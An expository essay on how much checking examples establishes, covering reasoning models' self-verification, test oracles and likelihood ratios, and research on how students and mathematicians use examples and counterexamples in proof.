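# When does generating test cases make a model's reasoning more trustworthy?

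## What can checking an example establish?

Checking an example means trying a general claim, a formula or a program on one input and comparing the result with what a correct answer would give. For example, a pupil who has simplified an expression might put x = 2 into both versions to see whether they agree, and a programmer might run a new sorting routine on a list of five names. Language models check their own answers in the same way, by substituting numbers into a formula, writing small tests for a program, or looking for a case that breaks a claim. Sometimes this catches a real error, and sometimes it only makes a wrong answer look more reliable. Mathematics and software testing provide most of the terms for distinguishing these outcomes, and probability theory provides a way to measure how much evidence a passed check gives.

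Much of this checking happens inside reasoning models, which are language models that write a long stretch of working before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a verifier scores each attempt, and training raises the probability of the kind of working that succeeded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verifiers including exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests, proof checkers and models trained to judge. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) sorts the reflective steps in the working into rethinking, where the model changes its approach, and rechecking, where it redoes a calculation or compares a result with the problem's constraints. Trying an example is one way to recheck a result.

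### Working an example in text and running it as code

A model can work through an example in its own text. In an illustration from *ReMind* (2025), the model receives a program that adds one to every number in a list, along with the list 1, 2, 2, 1, and writes that the output will be 2, 3, 3, 2. *ReMind* calls this task deductive code reasoning. Alternatively, the model can write code and pass it to an interpreter, a program that executes the code mechanically and returns the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early method of this kind, program-aided language, in which the model only has to turn the problem into executable steps.

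It matters a good deal whether code is actually run or the model only simulates the run in text. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated writing code from running it. Six models attempted 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as arithmetic, sorting and graph problems, in three ways. Their answers were correct 17.2% of the time when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and simulated its run in text, and 48.8% when that same program was run in a real Python interpreter. Nearly all of the improvement came from running the code. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or dated by late-2026 standards, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute scores.

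Newer models are much better at working out results in text, but they still make mistakes. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, asked models to predict the behavior of 371 Python and C++ programs without tools or any way to run them. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, predicted the final output correctly 93.0% of the time on inputs that produced shorter runs and 77.0% on inputs that produced longer ones. Its accuracy was about 65% when it had to predict the values of certain variables during a loop or just after it. With minimal reasoning, the same model got 46% of final outputs right on the shorter runs and 33% on the longer ones. The longer inputs also changed the values and the size of the answers, so length alone may not explain the lower accuracy on longer runs. Still, a result that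 a model works out in text is a prediction, and on long examples it is wrong fairly often.

### Refuting a claim and supporting it

A *conjecture* is a general claim whose truth is still open, such as "every multiple of six is abundant". A *test case* is one input together with the result that a correct answer should give on it. Software testers call the source of that expected result the *oracle*. It may be a written specification, an older program that people trust, a person who knows the subject, or the model's own prediction. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden and notes that many systems have no automatic oracle, so a human must judge each output. A *self-generated test* is a test case that a model writes for its own answer.

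Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct; in general no test oracle is both. An unsound oracle can produce a *false pass*, a wrong answer that passes its tests. An incomplete oracle can produce a *false alarm*, a right answer that fails because the test is wrong. A false pass can also happen with a perfect oracle, if the tester chooses a case on which the wrong answer gives the right result.

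A *counterexample* is a single case in which a general claim fails, and it is enough to refute the claim because the claim covers every case. Cases that fit the claim don't prove it if others remain untried, because one of those may fail. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming*, testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying every possible multiplication, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but all of them had to be right because nobody could know beforehand which ones its users would need. Dijkstra concluded that confidence has to come from examining how the mechanism works inside, and that testing a sample of inputs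 is a poor substitute.

The rule has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's line, points out that exhaustive testing proves correctness when there are few possible inputs. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that if the program is correct for one input in a class it is correct for all of them, and then test one input from each class. In this second method, the tests complete a proof, and the argument about the classes extends their results to the untested inputs.

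### Multiples of six

How much checking an example can establish depends on the example, as a conjecture in number theory shows. A whole number n is abundant if its divisors, including 1 and n itself, add up to more than 2n, perfect if they add up to exactly 2n, and deficient if they add up to less. The conjecture is that a number is abundant if and only if it is a multiple of six. The "if" direction is that every multiple of six is abundant, and the "only if" direction is that every abundant number is a multiple of six.

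The conjecture that a number is abundant exactly when it is a multiple of six is false in both directions, although the obvious test cases support it. The divisors of 12, 18, 24 and 30 add up to 28, 39, 60 and 72, and each total is more than twice the number. But the divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to exactly 12, so 6 is a multiple of six that is perfect and not abundant. The divisors of 20 are 1, 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20, which add up to 42, so 20 is an abundant number that is not a multiple of six.

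Testing more multiples of six would never have exposed the problem. Any multiple of six larger than 6 has the form 6k with k greater than 1, and its divisors include 1, k, 2k, 3k and 6k. These add up to 12k + 1, which is more than twice 6k, so every multiple of six from 12 onwards is abundant. Only an abundant number that is *not* a multiple of six can refute the "only if" direction. There are six of these below 100: 20, 40, 56, 70, 80 and 88. Someone who picks at random from the non-multiples of six under 100 will hit one about 7% of the time, but someone who reads down a list of abundant numbers, looking for one that six does not divide, will find 20 in third place.

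This conjecture comes from an interview study by Alcock and Inglis, *Doctoral students’ use of examples in evaluating and proving conjectures*. They gave it to two successful mathematics research students, whom they call David and Chris. David noted almost immediately that 6 is perfect, asked for some examples, and picked 20 from the interviewer's card, which was enough to refute the conjecture. Chris used seven examples without refuting it, though partly to get a feel for an unfamiliar concept. After noticing that every abundant number seemed to be a multiple of six, Chris proposed to check this on "a very large multiple of 6" and chose 1200, which could not have refuted the pattern because it is a multiple of six. Chris then considered trying six million, and noticed 20 only when the interviewer pointed back to the first few numbers on the card. Two interviews show nothing about mathematicians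 in general.

### What a pass is worth

A mathematical counterexample, once somebody has verified it, ends the argument. Most checks on a model's answer are weaker than that, because the test itself may be faulty, and the outcome can then only shift the odds. Doctors have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests and deal with it by means of a likelihood ratio. As *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains it, the ratio for a positive result is the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, divided by the probability that a person without it does. A ratio of 1 means that the result has no diagnostic value. For a check on an answer the corresponding quantity is

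P(pass | answer right) / P(pass | answer wrong),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A useful check is one that right answers usually pass and wrong answers usually fail. The first half of that is easy to arrange, and worth nothing without the second.

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new probability. In the form that *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* gives for a positive medical test, carried over to answers, it reads

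P(right | pass) = P(right) × P(pass | right) / (P(right) × P(pass | right) + P(wrong) × P(pass | wrong)).

Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 70% of the time, and that a certain test is passed by 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so the ratio of the two pass rates is 3. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 630 of those pass, while 300 are wrong and 90 of those pass. So 630 of the 720 answers that pass are right, and a pass raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 87.5%. Of the 280 answers that fail, 70 are right, so a failure lowers the probability to 25%.

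A test is less informative when it shares a mistake with the answer. For example, the model may misread the question and work out the expected result from the same misreading. If wrong answers then pass 80% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.125. Of the 870 answers that pass, 630 are right, so a pass raises the probability that an answer is right only from 70% to 72%. A failure is not very informative either, because 70 of the 130 failing answers are right, which leaves a probability of 54%. An observer would see the model pass 87% of its own tests but learn very little about whether its answers are right.

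Adding tests helps only if they can fail for different reasons. If the tests err independently, two passes on tests with a likelihood ratio of 3 raise the probability to about 95%. With a ratio of 1.125, it would take about nine independent passes to match one pass on a test with a ratio of 3, and tests that rest on the same misreading are not independent. In the extreme case, a test provides no evidence. A multiple of six such as 1200 passes a test of the claim that every abundant number is a multiple of six whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is exactly 1, and testing more multiples of six does not change the probability.

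For any test, the tester's confidence after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must also average to the confidence they started with. In the first example, 72% of answers pass, which raises confidence in them to 87.5%, and 28% fail, which lowers it to 25%. The average is the original 70%. So if a failure would have left the tester just as confident as before, a pass cannot justify more confidence.

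In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) starts from a similar idea, that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. But Mayo distrusts likelihood ratios as a measure of this, for two reasons that apply here. First, a ratio computed from the reported data can ignore how somebody selected them. Suppose a model writes up to three tests and reports the first that passes. If the tests err independently, a wrong answer now gets a pass about 66% of the time instead of 30%, and the probability that an answer with a reported pass is right is 78% instead of 87.5%. The probabilities have to describe the whole procedure, including the discarded tests. Second, a ratio may compare a claim with only one convenient rival. "Right" and "wrong" cover every possibility, but "wrong" includes different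 kinds of error. A test that catches every arithmetic slip may catch no misreadings, so P(pass | wrong) has to average over both in the proportions in which the model makes them. Estimating that average requires many answers whose correctness somebody has established by other means, so a single transcript isn't enough.

### Four ways for a check to go wrong

The first is a poor choice of case. The tester works the example correctly, but the claim would have passed even if it were false, as with 1200. This raises P(pass | wrong) towards P(pass | right), which moves the ratio closer to 1.

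The second is a wrong expected result. Some books define an abundant number by leaving n itself out of the sum of divisors and comparing the total with n. A tester who confuses the definitions, leaving n out but still comparing with 2n, gets 22 against 40 for the number 20, declares it deficient, and misses a genuine counterexample, which is a false pass. The same mistake gives 16 against 24 for the number 12 and raises a false alarm, because 12 then looks like a counterexample to the "if" direction when it isn't one. When a model writes both a program and its tests, the expected results may copy the program's bug, and the errors are then mostly false passes.

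A tester can also have the right case and the right facts and still misread the outcome. Chris had 20 on the card under abundant numbers, yet said the claim was "certainly true" for the first few. Chris had also written out the factors of 6, a perfect number, without noticing that 6 refuted the other direction of the claim. The logician John Corcoran (2005) points out in *Counterexamples and Proexamples* that producing a counterexample does not demonstrate that it is one. Someone still has to show that it falls under the claim and that the claim fails for it. A related risk is that a model simulating a program in text may compare a correct expected result with an output the program would never have produced.

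Lastly, a tester can draw a conclusion that goes beyond the cases. Students do this when they accept a handful of examples as a proof, and it can happen even when the tester has chosen, computed and read every case correctly. The cases 12, 18, 24 and 30 prove that every multiple of six from 12 to 30 is abundant. They do not prove it for 36, which needs either its own calculation or the argument about 6k. A tester can also conclude too much from a counterexample. The failure at 6 refutes the claim that every multiple of six is abundant, but a tester who then gave up on the pattern would miss the true theorem that every larger multiple of six is abundant.

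## How do students use examples to check a claim?

Researchers have documented for decades that students accept a handful of examples as proof, and some language models likewise accept a formula as correct after trying a few numbers. Nicolas Balacheff's *Um estudo dos processos de prova dos alunos no colégio* (2022), the Portuguese translation of a 1988 paper, describes a classic study in which 14 pairs of pupils aged 13 and 14 had to work out how to calculate a polygon's number of diagonals from its number of vertices, or corners. Each pair wrote its method as a message to other pupils, sharing one pencil so that they had to agree on what to write. An observer stayed neutral until they announced a final answer, and then showed them counterexamples.

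A polygon with n vertices has n(n − 3)/2 diagonals. Each vertex has n − 3 diagonals, one to every vertex except itself and its two neighbors. Multiplying by n counts every diagonal twice, once from each end, so dividing by 2 gives the total. A square has 2 diagonals, a pentagon 5, a hexagon 9 and a heptagon 14.

### Balacheff's levels

Balacheff sorted the pupils' arguments by how they used examples. At the lowest level, *naive empiricism*, a pupil checks a few convenient cases and concludes that the claim always holds. Thomas Varghese (2011), in *Considerations Concerning Balacheff's 1988 Taxonomy of Mathematical Proofs*, retells the case of Pierre and Mathieu, who looked at a square, a hexagon and an octagon and concluded that the number of diagonals is half the number of vertices. This is right for the square, but a hexagon has 9 diagonals and an octagon has 20. Balacheff links the formula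 to a mistaken idea of a diagonal as a line through the center of a regular polygon. A hexagon has three such lines and an octagon has four, so every case seems to fit the formula for a pupil with that idea. Because the pupil's expected results and the formula both rest on this misunderstanding, testing more regular polygons with an even number of sides would not reveal it.

In a *crucial experiment*, the pupil worries that a few cases may not be enough and picks a demanding one to settle the matter. Nadine and Elisabeth found 9 diagonals in a hexagon, predicted that a seventh vertex would add five, making 14, and confirmed this by drawing it. They then planned to try 15 vertices, because they thought a rule that worked there would work for any number, but they ended up drawing a polygon with ten. They predicted 35 diagonals, counted 35 and accepted the rule. The rule was correct, and the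 test was a good one because few wrong rules would have given exactly 35, but a single polygon can't show that the rule holds for all the others.

A *generic example* is a particular case worked through so that the same steps clearly apply to every case. Christophe and Bertrand used a heptagon. Four diagonals leave each of its seven vertices, which makes 28 ends and therefore 14 diagonals, and the same reasoning works for any number of vertices. They then wrote the method without mentioning the heptagon. For each vertex, they subtracted the vertex itself and its two neighbors from the total number of vertices, then multiplied the result by that total and divided by two. Balacheff calls an argument that no longer refers to a particular case a *thought experiment*, and ranks it above the generic example.

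The levels describe arguments rather than pupils, since the same pupils worked at different levels at different moments. Some who had found a generic example still ran a crucial experiment for reassurance. The level can also be hard to identify from written work, as Varghese found after giving the diagonals problem to 17 trainee secondary teachers. Varghese gives the example of a child who has to show that infinitely many number sentences equal 10 and starts with 200 − 200 + 10. The 200 might be the first number that came to mind, a deliberately large one, or a stand-in for any number. The calculation counts as a generic example only because the child adds that the same will hold for any starting number.

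The pupils did not always respond to counterexamples as a mathematician would expect. Evelyne and Christine believed that the number of diagonals was half the number of vertices. When they met a polygon with seven vertices, they redefined a polygon as a shape whose sides come in parallel pairs, and they ruled out the triangle because it has no diagonals. Lionel and Laurent started from n(n − 3), which predicts 10 diagonals for a pentagon. When they counted 5, they divided the formula by two only because 5 is half of 10. The new formula was correct, but they had fitted it to the pentagon and had no reason to expect it to work for other polygons.

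### The empirical proof scheme

Guershon Harel and Larry Sowder ask what convinces people, whereas Balacheff looked at how pupils use an example. In their terms, a person's *proof scheme* is whatever that person uses to remove their own and others' doubts about a claim. In *Toward Comprehensive Perspectives on the Learning and Teaching of Proof*, Harel and Sowder distinguish three classes. A student with an external proof scheme relies on a teacher or a book, on the look of an argument, or on symbols that mean nothing to the student. A student with an *empirical proof scheme* relies on examples or on how things appear. A student with a deductive proof scheme relies on logical inference that covers every case.

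Their example is the rule that the logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms of its factors, however many factors there are. One student checked that log(4 × 3 × 7) and log 4 + log 3 + log 7 both come to 1.924, did the same for 4, 3 and 6, which gives 1.857 both ways, and declared the rule proved. Both checks used three factors, so they did not test whether the rule holds for other numbers of factors. Another student started with the rule for two factors, treated the product of the second and third factors as a single number to get the rule for three, and observed that the same step can be repeated for any number of factors.

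Naive empiricism and the crucial experiment both belong to the empirical proof scheme, because in each the student is convinced by results that happened to agree with the claim. A generic example may look the same on paper, but it can express a deductive argument if the reader sees which steps would still hold with different numbers.

### How many learners accept examples as proof?

The best-known figures concern people who were training to teach young children. Martin and Harel (1989), in *Proof Frames of Preservice Elementary Teachers*, asked 101 of them to judge arguments for mathematical statements, some deductive and some consisting of examples. The education committee of the European Mathematical Society reviewed this research in the EMS Newsletter (2011). By its account, between 50% and 80% of the trainees accepted "proofs" by example, depending on the statement, and fewer than 10%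 consistently rejected all four that they saw. The trainees had already received explicit teaching about the nature of proof. One of the statements was that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. (The committee speaks of four statements, while the abstract of the original paper mentions only a familiar and an unfamiliar one.)

More than 60% of the trainees also accepted a correct deductive argument, and over a third accepted both example-based and deductive arguments. But 38% accepted an *incorrect* deductive argument for the familiar statement, and 52% did so for the unfamiliar one. Many trainees had trouble judging arguments of any kind, so a special faith in examples can't explain all the figures.

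A much larger survey, Healy and Hoyles's (2000) *A Study of Proof Conceptions in Algebra*, looked separately at what pupils write and what they believe. It studied high-attaining pupils aged 14 and 15. According to the EMS committee, there were 2,459 of them, in 94 classes across England, from roughly the top quarter of attainment. The pupils wrote their own proofs, then chose from a set of arguments the one closest to their own approach and the one they thought would earn the best mark. Even on fairly simple and familiar questions, checking examples was the most popular way of answering, used by 34% on average, and the share was much higher on harder questions. Yet most pupils knew that examples have limits as proof. They often chose an argument by example as closest to their own approach, but seldom as the one that would earn the best mark, for which algebra was the favorite.

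University mathematics students are harder to persuade with examples. In a 2010 study by Keith Weber, mathematics majors did not regard empirical arguments as proofs. Andreas Stylianides (2011), in an interview published with the teaching article *Breaking the Equation 'Empirical Argument = Proof'*, describes university students who were asked to write a proof and then criticize it. Many wrote an argument from examples, then said they knew it wasn't a proof but had found nothing better. So counting the students who argue from examples will overstate how many think examples are enough. This explanation fits the trainee teachers' results less well, because they were judging finished arguments rather than writing their own.

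The EMS committee suggests that students rely on examples because they do so in everyday life, where most rules have exceptions and a few good cases are a sensible basis for belief. The committee also describes research by Efraim Fischbein in which some high school students agreed that a proof was correct and covered every case, yet thought a counterexample might still turn up and wanted more examples to be sure.

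### Does producing examples help?

Examples that don't prove a claim may still help a student understand it well enough to prove it. Many researchers have recommended that teachers ask students to generate their own examples of a new concept. Iannone, Inglis and colleagues (2010), in *Does Generating Examples Aid Proof Production?*, found little evidence for this advice. The direct support came from seven students in two earlier studies who had generated examples without prompting, and they had limited success with the proofs that followed.

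Iannone and colleagues taught 53 mathematics undergraduates at four highly ranked universities in Britain and the United States a new definition, in which a function is "fine" if it equals zero at every whole number, as sin(πx) does. They randomly assigned 25 students to produce examples, such as a fine function that is not continuous, and 28 to read worked solutions to the same tasks. Everyone then had 20 minutes to prove four statements, such as that the sum of two fine functions is fine. The students who had generated examples did slightly worse, by 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0.66 worse to 0.42 better).

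That interval makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves room for a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. With groups this size, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is nearly 0.8 standard deviations. The experiment also compared generating examples only with reading them, not with having none. Since all four statements were true, it doesn't show whether students who generate examples are better at noticing a false claim.

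A second study by the same researchers looked at how students find examples. It used three strategies that Samuele Antonini had identified in 2006 among mathematics research students:

- *Trial and error*: recall familiar objects and test each one against the requirements.
- *Transformation*: take an object that meets some of the requirements and alter it until it meets them all.
- *Analysis*: suppose that the object exists and work out what else must be true of it, until this suggests an example or a way to build one.

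Nine undergraduates made 62 attempts to produce examples in interviews, and the researchers judged 30 successful. The students used trial and error in 51 attempts (82%) and transformation in the other 11. None of them clearly used analysis, which Antonini's research students turned to when the other strategies failed.

Some students skipped the testing step of trial and error. Here, a function f is "preserved" on a set A if f(a) is in A whenever a is. One task asked for a function on the real numbers that is preserved on the non-zero numbers but not on the set containing only zero. A student offered 1/x, noticed that it has no value at zero, and kept it because "it feels all right to me". The constant function f(x) = 1 would have worked.

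An example that the researchers present as a success has a similar problem. The task was to find a function that has a local minimum between −1 and 0 and maps that interval into itself. The printed answer is f(x) = (x + ½)². Substituting x = 0 shows the error, because f(0) = ¼ lies outside the interval. Subtracting ½ from the function would fix it. The student may have made the error, or it may have been introduced during publication.

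The study shows that capable undergraduates sometimes leave an example unchecked, but with nine students it is too small to show how common this is. The same nine students made all 62 attempts, so the attempts are not independent. Two students made 15 attempts between them and succeeded on all of them, which accounts for half of the successes. The other seven succeeded on 15 of 47. Transformation worked in 6 of 11 attempts and trial and error in 24 of 51, but one student produced four of the six transformation successes, so the comparison is very weak evidence about which strategy is better.

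### A lesson in distrusting patterns

*Facilitating the Transition from Empirical Arguments to Proof* (Stylianides and Stylianides, 2009) describes a teaching sequence designed to show students why examples are not enough to prove a claim. The sequence came out of a four-year project in a university mathematics course for future elementary teachers. *Breaking the equation 'empirical argument = proof'*, by Andreas Stylianides, describes a version that took about an hour with a high-attaining class of 14- and 15-year-olds.

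The pupils first had to say how many 3-by-3 squares there are in a 60-by-60 grid. They counted 4 in a 4-by-4 grid and 9 in a 5-by-5 grid, guessed the formula (n − 2)² for an n-by-n grid, and calculated 58² = 3,364. Some also tried a 6-by-6 grid. When the teacher asked why they were sure, they answered that the formula had worked every time. The formula is correct because the top left corner of a 3-by-3 square can occupy n − 2 positions across the grid and n − 2 down it, but the teacher didn't tell them this yet.

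Next they put spots on a circle, joined every pair with a straight line, and looked for the largest possible number of regions inside the circle. Three spots give 4 regions, four give 8 and five give 16, which suggests 2ⁿ⁻¹ regions for n spots, or 16,384 for 15 spots. But six spots give at most 31 regions, not 32. The circle starts as one region, and each new line adds one region plus another for every line it crosses. Every pair of spots gives a line and every four spots give one crossing, so six spots have 15 lines and 15 crossings, which makes 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions. (In a regular hexagon three lines meet at the center, which leaves only 30.) For 15 spots, the same count gives 1 + 105 + 1,365 = 1,471 regions, less than a tenth of 16,384.

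Alloprof, a homework-help service in Quebec, tells secondary pupils that three valid examples are generally enough evidence for a conjecture. The false pattern that regions double with each added spot meets that standard, since it holds for three, four and five spots. Checking six spots doesn't always reveal the error, because some students expect 32 regions so strongly that they count 32 in a diagram that has fewer. Stylianides says that this happened even at university.

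After the circle problem, several pupils wanted to test more cases, and more varied ones. One suggested trying 1, 75 and 100 spots. The last activity dealt with that idea by presenting a claim about square numbers that holds for septillions of cases before it fails. The standard example of this size is the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a square number when n is a positive whole number. For n = 1 it gives 1,142, which falls between 33² and 34², and for n = 2 it gives 4,565, between 67² and 68². The first counterexample is

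n = 30,693,385,322,765,657,197,397,208.

A computer testing a billion values a second would take nearly a billion years to reach the counterexample. Mathematicians can find it quickly because the theory of such equations guarantees that a solution exists and gives a method for calculating it. Reasoning about the claim refutes it, even though any practical amount of testing from n = 1 upwards would support it.

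These activities address both choosing cases poorly and concluding more than the cases support. Writers sometimes treat these two mistakes as one, called "confirmatory bias". For example, a pupil who tries three, four and five spots and calls the formula a guess has chosen weak cases but drawn no wrong conclusion. A pupil who tests a pattern at 1, 75 and 100 and declares it proved has chosen more varied cases but still concluded too much. Psychologists use Peter Wason's rule-discovery task to study how people choose cases.

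By the end of the lesson the pupils were suspicious of both small and large sets of examples. One said that you could trust a pattern "when you cannot find one [a counterexample], until you are dead". Stylianides reports what pupils said and wrote during the lesson, without a comparison class, so it is unclear how long the suspicion lasted or whether it improved their later work. In the following lessons the teacher introduced criteria for a proof, and the class returned to the grid and proved the formula with some help.

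### Seeing the general case in one example

A well-chosen example can help students take that step from distrusting examples to finding a proof. Zaslavsky, Aricha-Metzer and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Use of Examples for Proving*, interviewed 39 students from middle school to university and showed many of them examples laid out to bring out the general argument. One concerned the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The interviewer wrote 852 as

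852 = (8 × 99) + (5 × 9) + (8 + 5 + 2).

The first two terms are multiples of 3 whatever the digits, so the number is a multiple of 3 exactly when the last bracket is. The same rearrangement works for longer numbers, because 999, 9,999 and so on are also multiples of 3.

In another task, the high school students all believed at first that the sum of any five consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 5, mostly because it had worked when they tried it. Thirteen of the 17 could not explain why. The interviewer then showed 15 of them the sum 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 rewritten as (7 − 2) + (7 − 1) + 7 + (7 + 1) + (7 + 2), in which the additions and subtractions cancel to leave five sevens. Eleven used the rewritten sum to explain why the pattern holds for any odd number of consecutive numbers and fails for any even number of them, since there is then no middle number.

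Across the three tasks, Zaslavsky and colleagues judged that the examples helped students build or understand a general argument in 49 of 67 cases (73%). But the researchers chose the examples, arranged the numbers and had no comparison group, so the result does not show that students would find such examples by themselves. Not every student generalized beyond the particular numbers. An undergraduate called Daniel looked at the rearrangement of 852 and objected that "it only works for 852".

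## What do mathematicians do differently with examples?

Mathematicians often try examples, as do students who accept a few cases as proof. The two groups differ mostly in how they choose a case and what they expect to learn from it. Much of the evidence comes from one American research project. *Strategically Chosen Examples Leading to Proof Insight* (Lockwood, Ellis and colleagues, 2013) draws on the project's survey, in which about 220 people explained how they choose examples when exploring a new conjecture. The researchers also interviewed six mathematicians, and later another 13, as they worked on problems.

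The survey went to mathematics departments at 39 research universities, and about 55% of respondents were doctoral students in mathematics. The question was worded for people who sometimes use examples, and about 70 of the 291 respondents left it blank. Some of them may rarely use examples. The answers therefore show how people choose examples, but not how common it is to use them.

### Choosing a case

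Many respondents start with the easiest case and work upwards. An easy case shows what the claim means, and a badly wrong claim may fail there before anyone has spent time on a proof. Harder cases can show where a method works. One interview task asked which positive whole numbers cannot be written as a sum of two or more consecutive positive whole numbers. A mathematician whom the researchers call Dr. Chu had correctly guessed that these are the powers of 2, but got stuck on numbers that are divisible by 4 and not by 8. Dr. Chu tested whether these could all be sums of eight consecutive numbers. The first number tried, 20, was too small, but the next, 36, worked because it equals 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8. Starting one number later adds 8 to the total, so the method also works for 44, 52 and every larger number of this kind. Only 12, 20 and 28 need shorter sums.

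Others go straight to extreme cases. One respondent imagined a formula for the height of a ball thrown off a 5-meter building, e^(−t) + 4, where t is time. The formula gives the correct height of 5 meters at t = 0, but it approaches 4 as t grows, so the ball would never reach the ground. The case has to be extreme in a way that matters to the claim, though, and Chris's 1200 was not.

A third approach is to build an example with particular properties. Dr. Leonard wanted to refute a claim that any set meeting certain conditions contains two numbers whose greatest common divisor is prime. Leonard wrote down 4, 8, 12 and 20, where every pair has a greatest common divisor of 4, which is not prime. This set would be a counterexample if it also met the claim's conditions.

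People also rely on familiar cases, whose properties they don't have to work out. Dr. Hickson knew that 6 is perfect and so refuted the conjecture about multiples of six almost immediately, as David had. How well this works depends on the subject. One respondent found simple examples useful in geometry but typically misleading in graph theory, and others worked in fields where examples are hard to find or calculate.

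People may not do what they report doing. In a survey discussed in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), 92% of mathematicians agreed that they commonly skim a proof before reading it line by line. But when Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of ten mathematicians reading research papers of their own choice, none skimmed the paper first. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time, and mathematicians may use "skim" to mean something slower. The interviews on examples avoid part of this problem because the researchers watched people at work, but the problems were not the mathematicians' own, and the first group had only 15 to 20 minutes for each.

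### What the case is for

Respondents used examples to check whether a claim was plausible, to understand what it meant, and to try to disprove it. Dr. Wells first looked for an example to make sure that a conjecture's conditions could be met. The conjecture held for that example, which persuaded Wells to try to prove it rather than disprove it. Another respondent looks at objects that meet some of a conjecture's conditions but not others, to see why the conjecture includes the others. To disprove a claim about numbers, people may try zero, numbers close to zero, very large numbers and fractions.

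Examples can also suggest a conjecture. *Comprehensive example generation* (Lynch, Lockwood and Ellis, 2022) describes how mathematicians in 13 interviews made systematic lists of examples and searched them for patterns. For instance, listing which numbers up to 10 are sums of consecutive numbers shows that only 1, 2, 4 and 8 are not, which suggests that the exceptions are the powers of 2. A complete list also includes awkward cases that someone picking examples might skip.

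Lockwood and colleagues follow one mathematician, Dr. Felton, whose examples served several of these purposes. Felton was working on the conjecture that every divisor of a deficient number is deficient. Felton tried algebra first, got nowhere, and turned to examples. A counterexample would be a deficient number with a divisor that is not deficient, so Felton built numbers with 6 as a divisor, because 6 is perfect and only just fails to be deficient. An abundant divisor's surplus would have made it harder for the whole number to be deficient.

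Felton first tried 12, or 6 × 2, and saw that it might be a special case because 6 is exactly half of 12. Felton then tried 18, wrongly taking its divisor 9 to be non-deficient (the divisors of 9 add up to 13, which is less than 2 × 9). The third example was 66, or 6 × 11, whose divisors 11, 22 and 33 add up to 66 just as 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6. Felton called this "a duplication of the perfectness of six" and turned it into a proof. If a number a is not deficient, its divisors add up to at least 2a. Multiplying each of them by d gives different divisors of ad that add up to at least 2ad, so ad is not deficient either. A deficient number therefore cannot have a non-deficient divisor. The proof does not depend on the mistake about 9.

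The case of 66 tested the claim, which could have failed there, and also showed why the claim holds. This example may not be typical, since only 14 of the survey answers mentioned using examples to see how a proof might go.

### Going back and forth between proof and counterexample

Dr. Barton, another of the mathematicians interviewed, described switching between trying to prove a claim and trying to refute it. Barton works on a proof until some step won't go through, then tries to build a counterexample, which would have to be an object for which that step fails. If the attempt succeeds, the claim is false. If it fails, Barton asks what got in the way and whether that reason fills the gap in the proof. Even when it doesn't, it narrows down what a counterexample could be, and the next attempt starts from there.

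For example, one conjecture that Alcock and Inglis gave Chris and David was that if n is perfect, then kn is abundant for every positive whole number k. The divisors of n add up to 2n. Multiplying each of them by k gives a list of divisors of kn that add up to 2kn, so kn is abundant if it has at least one divisor that is not on the list. The proof is incomplete because it doesn't show that kn always has such a divisor.

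A counterexample would need a value of k for which the list contains every divisor of kn, including 1. The number 1 is on the list only if k times some divisor of n equals 1, which means that k must be 1. The claim fails in that case, because kn is just n, which is perfect. For every larger k, 1 is the extra divisor missing from the list, so the claim holds. The search for a counterexample has therefore produced one, along with a proof that the claim is true for every k greater than 1.

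A directed search like this can establish more than a long run of passed tests. Someone who tries to build a counterexample and can explain why none can exist has a proof. Without that explanation, they may only have looked in the wrong place. People also don't always put equal effort into proving and disproving a claim. Dr. Hickson thought it foolish to assume the answer, but admitted to starting with whichever side looked easier and switching reluctantly.

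### How far do students differ?

Lynch and Lockwood (2017), in *A comparison between mathematicians' and students' use of examples for conjecturing*, compared six mathematicians with 38 students from middle school to university. The two groups had broadly similar purposes for their examples and strategies for choosing them. They differed in whether their strategies suited their purposes, and in how the logical structure of a claim affected which examples they chose.

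The conjecture about multiples of six shows why both matter. The numbers 12 and 18 help someone understand what "abundant" means, but they are useless for testing whether every abundant number is a multiple of six. Felton chose 6 by working out which combination of properties the claim ruled out. A person can know the usual advice about trying simple, large and unusual numbers and still miss this step, because the advice doesn't depend on the claim being tested.

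The students and mathematicians differed in age, training and knowledge, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference in how they used examples, and six mathematicians are too few to measure the size of that difference. The comparison does fit the view of Zaslavsky and Knuth (2018), in *The complex interplay between examples and proving*, that reasoning from examples is a necessary foundation for learning to prove, rather than a habit students should quickly drop.

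### Chris and David again

Successful mathematicians also differ from one another. In interviews of about an hour, Chris considered 28 examples and David considered 9. Chris used them to get to know new concepts, test conjectures and check general arguments. David used them almost exclusively as counterexamples or to explain an argument to the interviewer.

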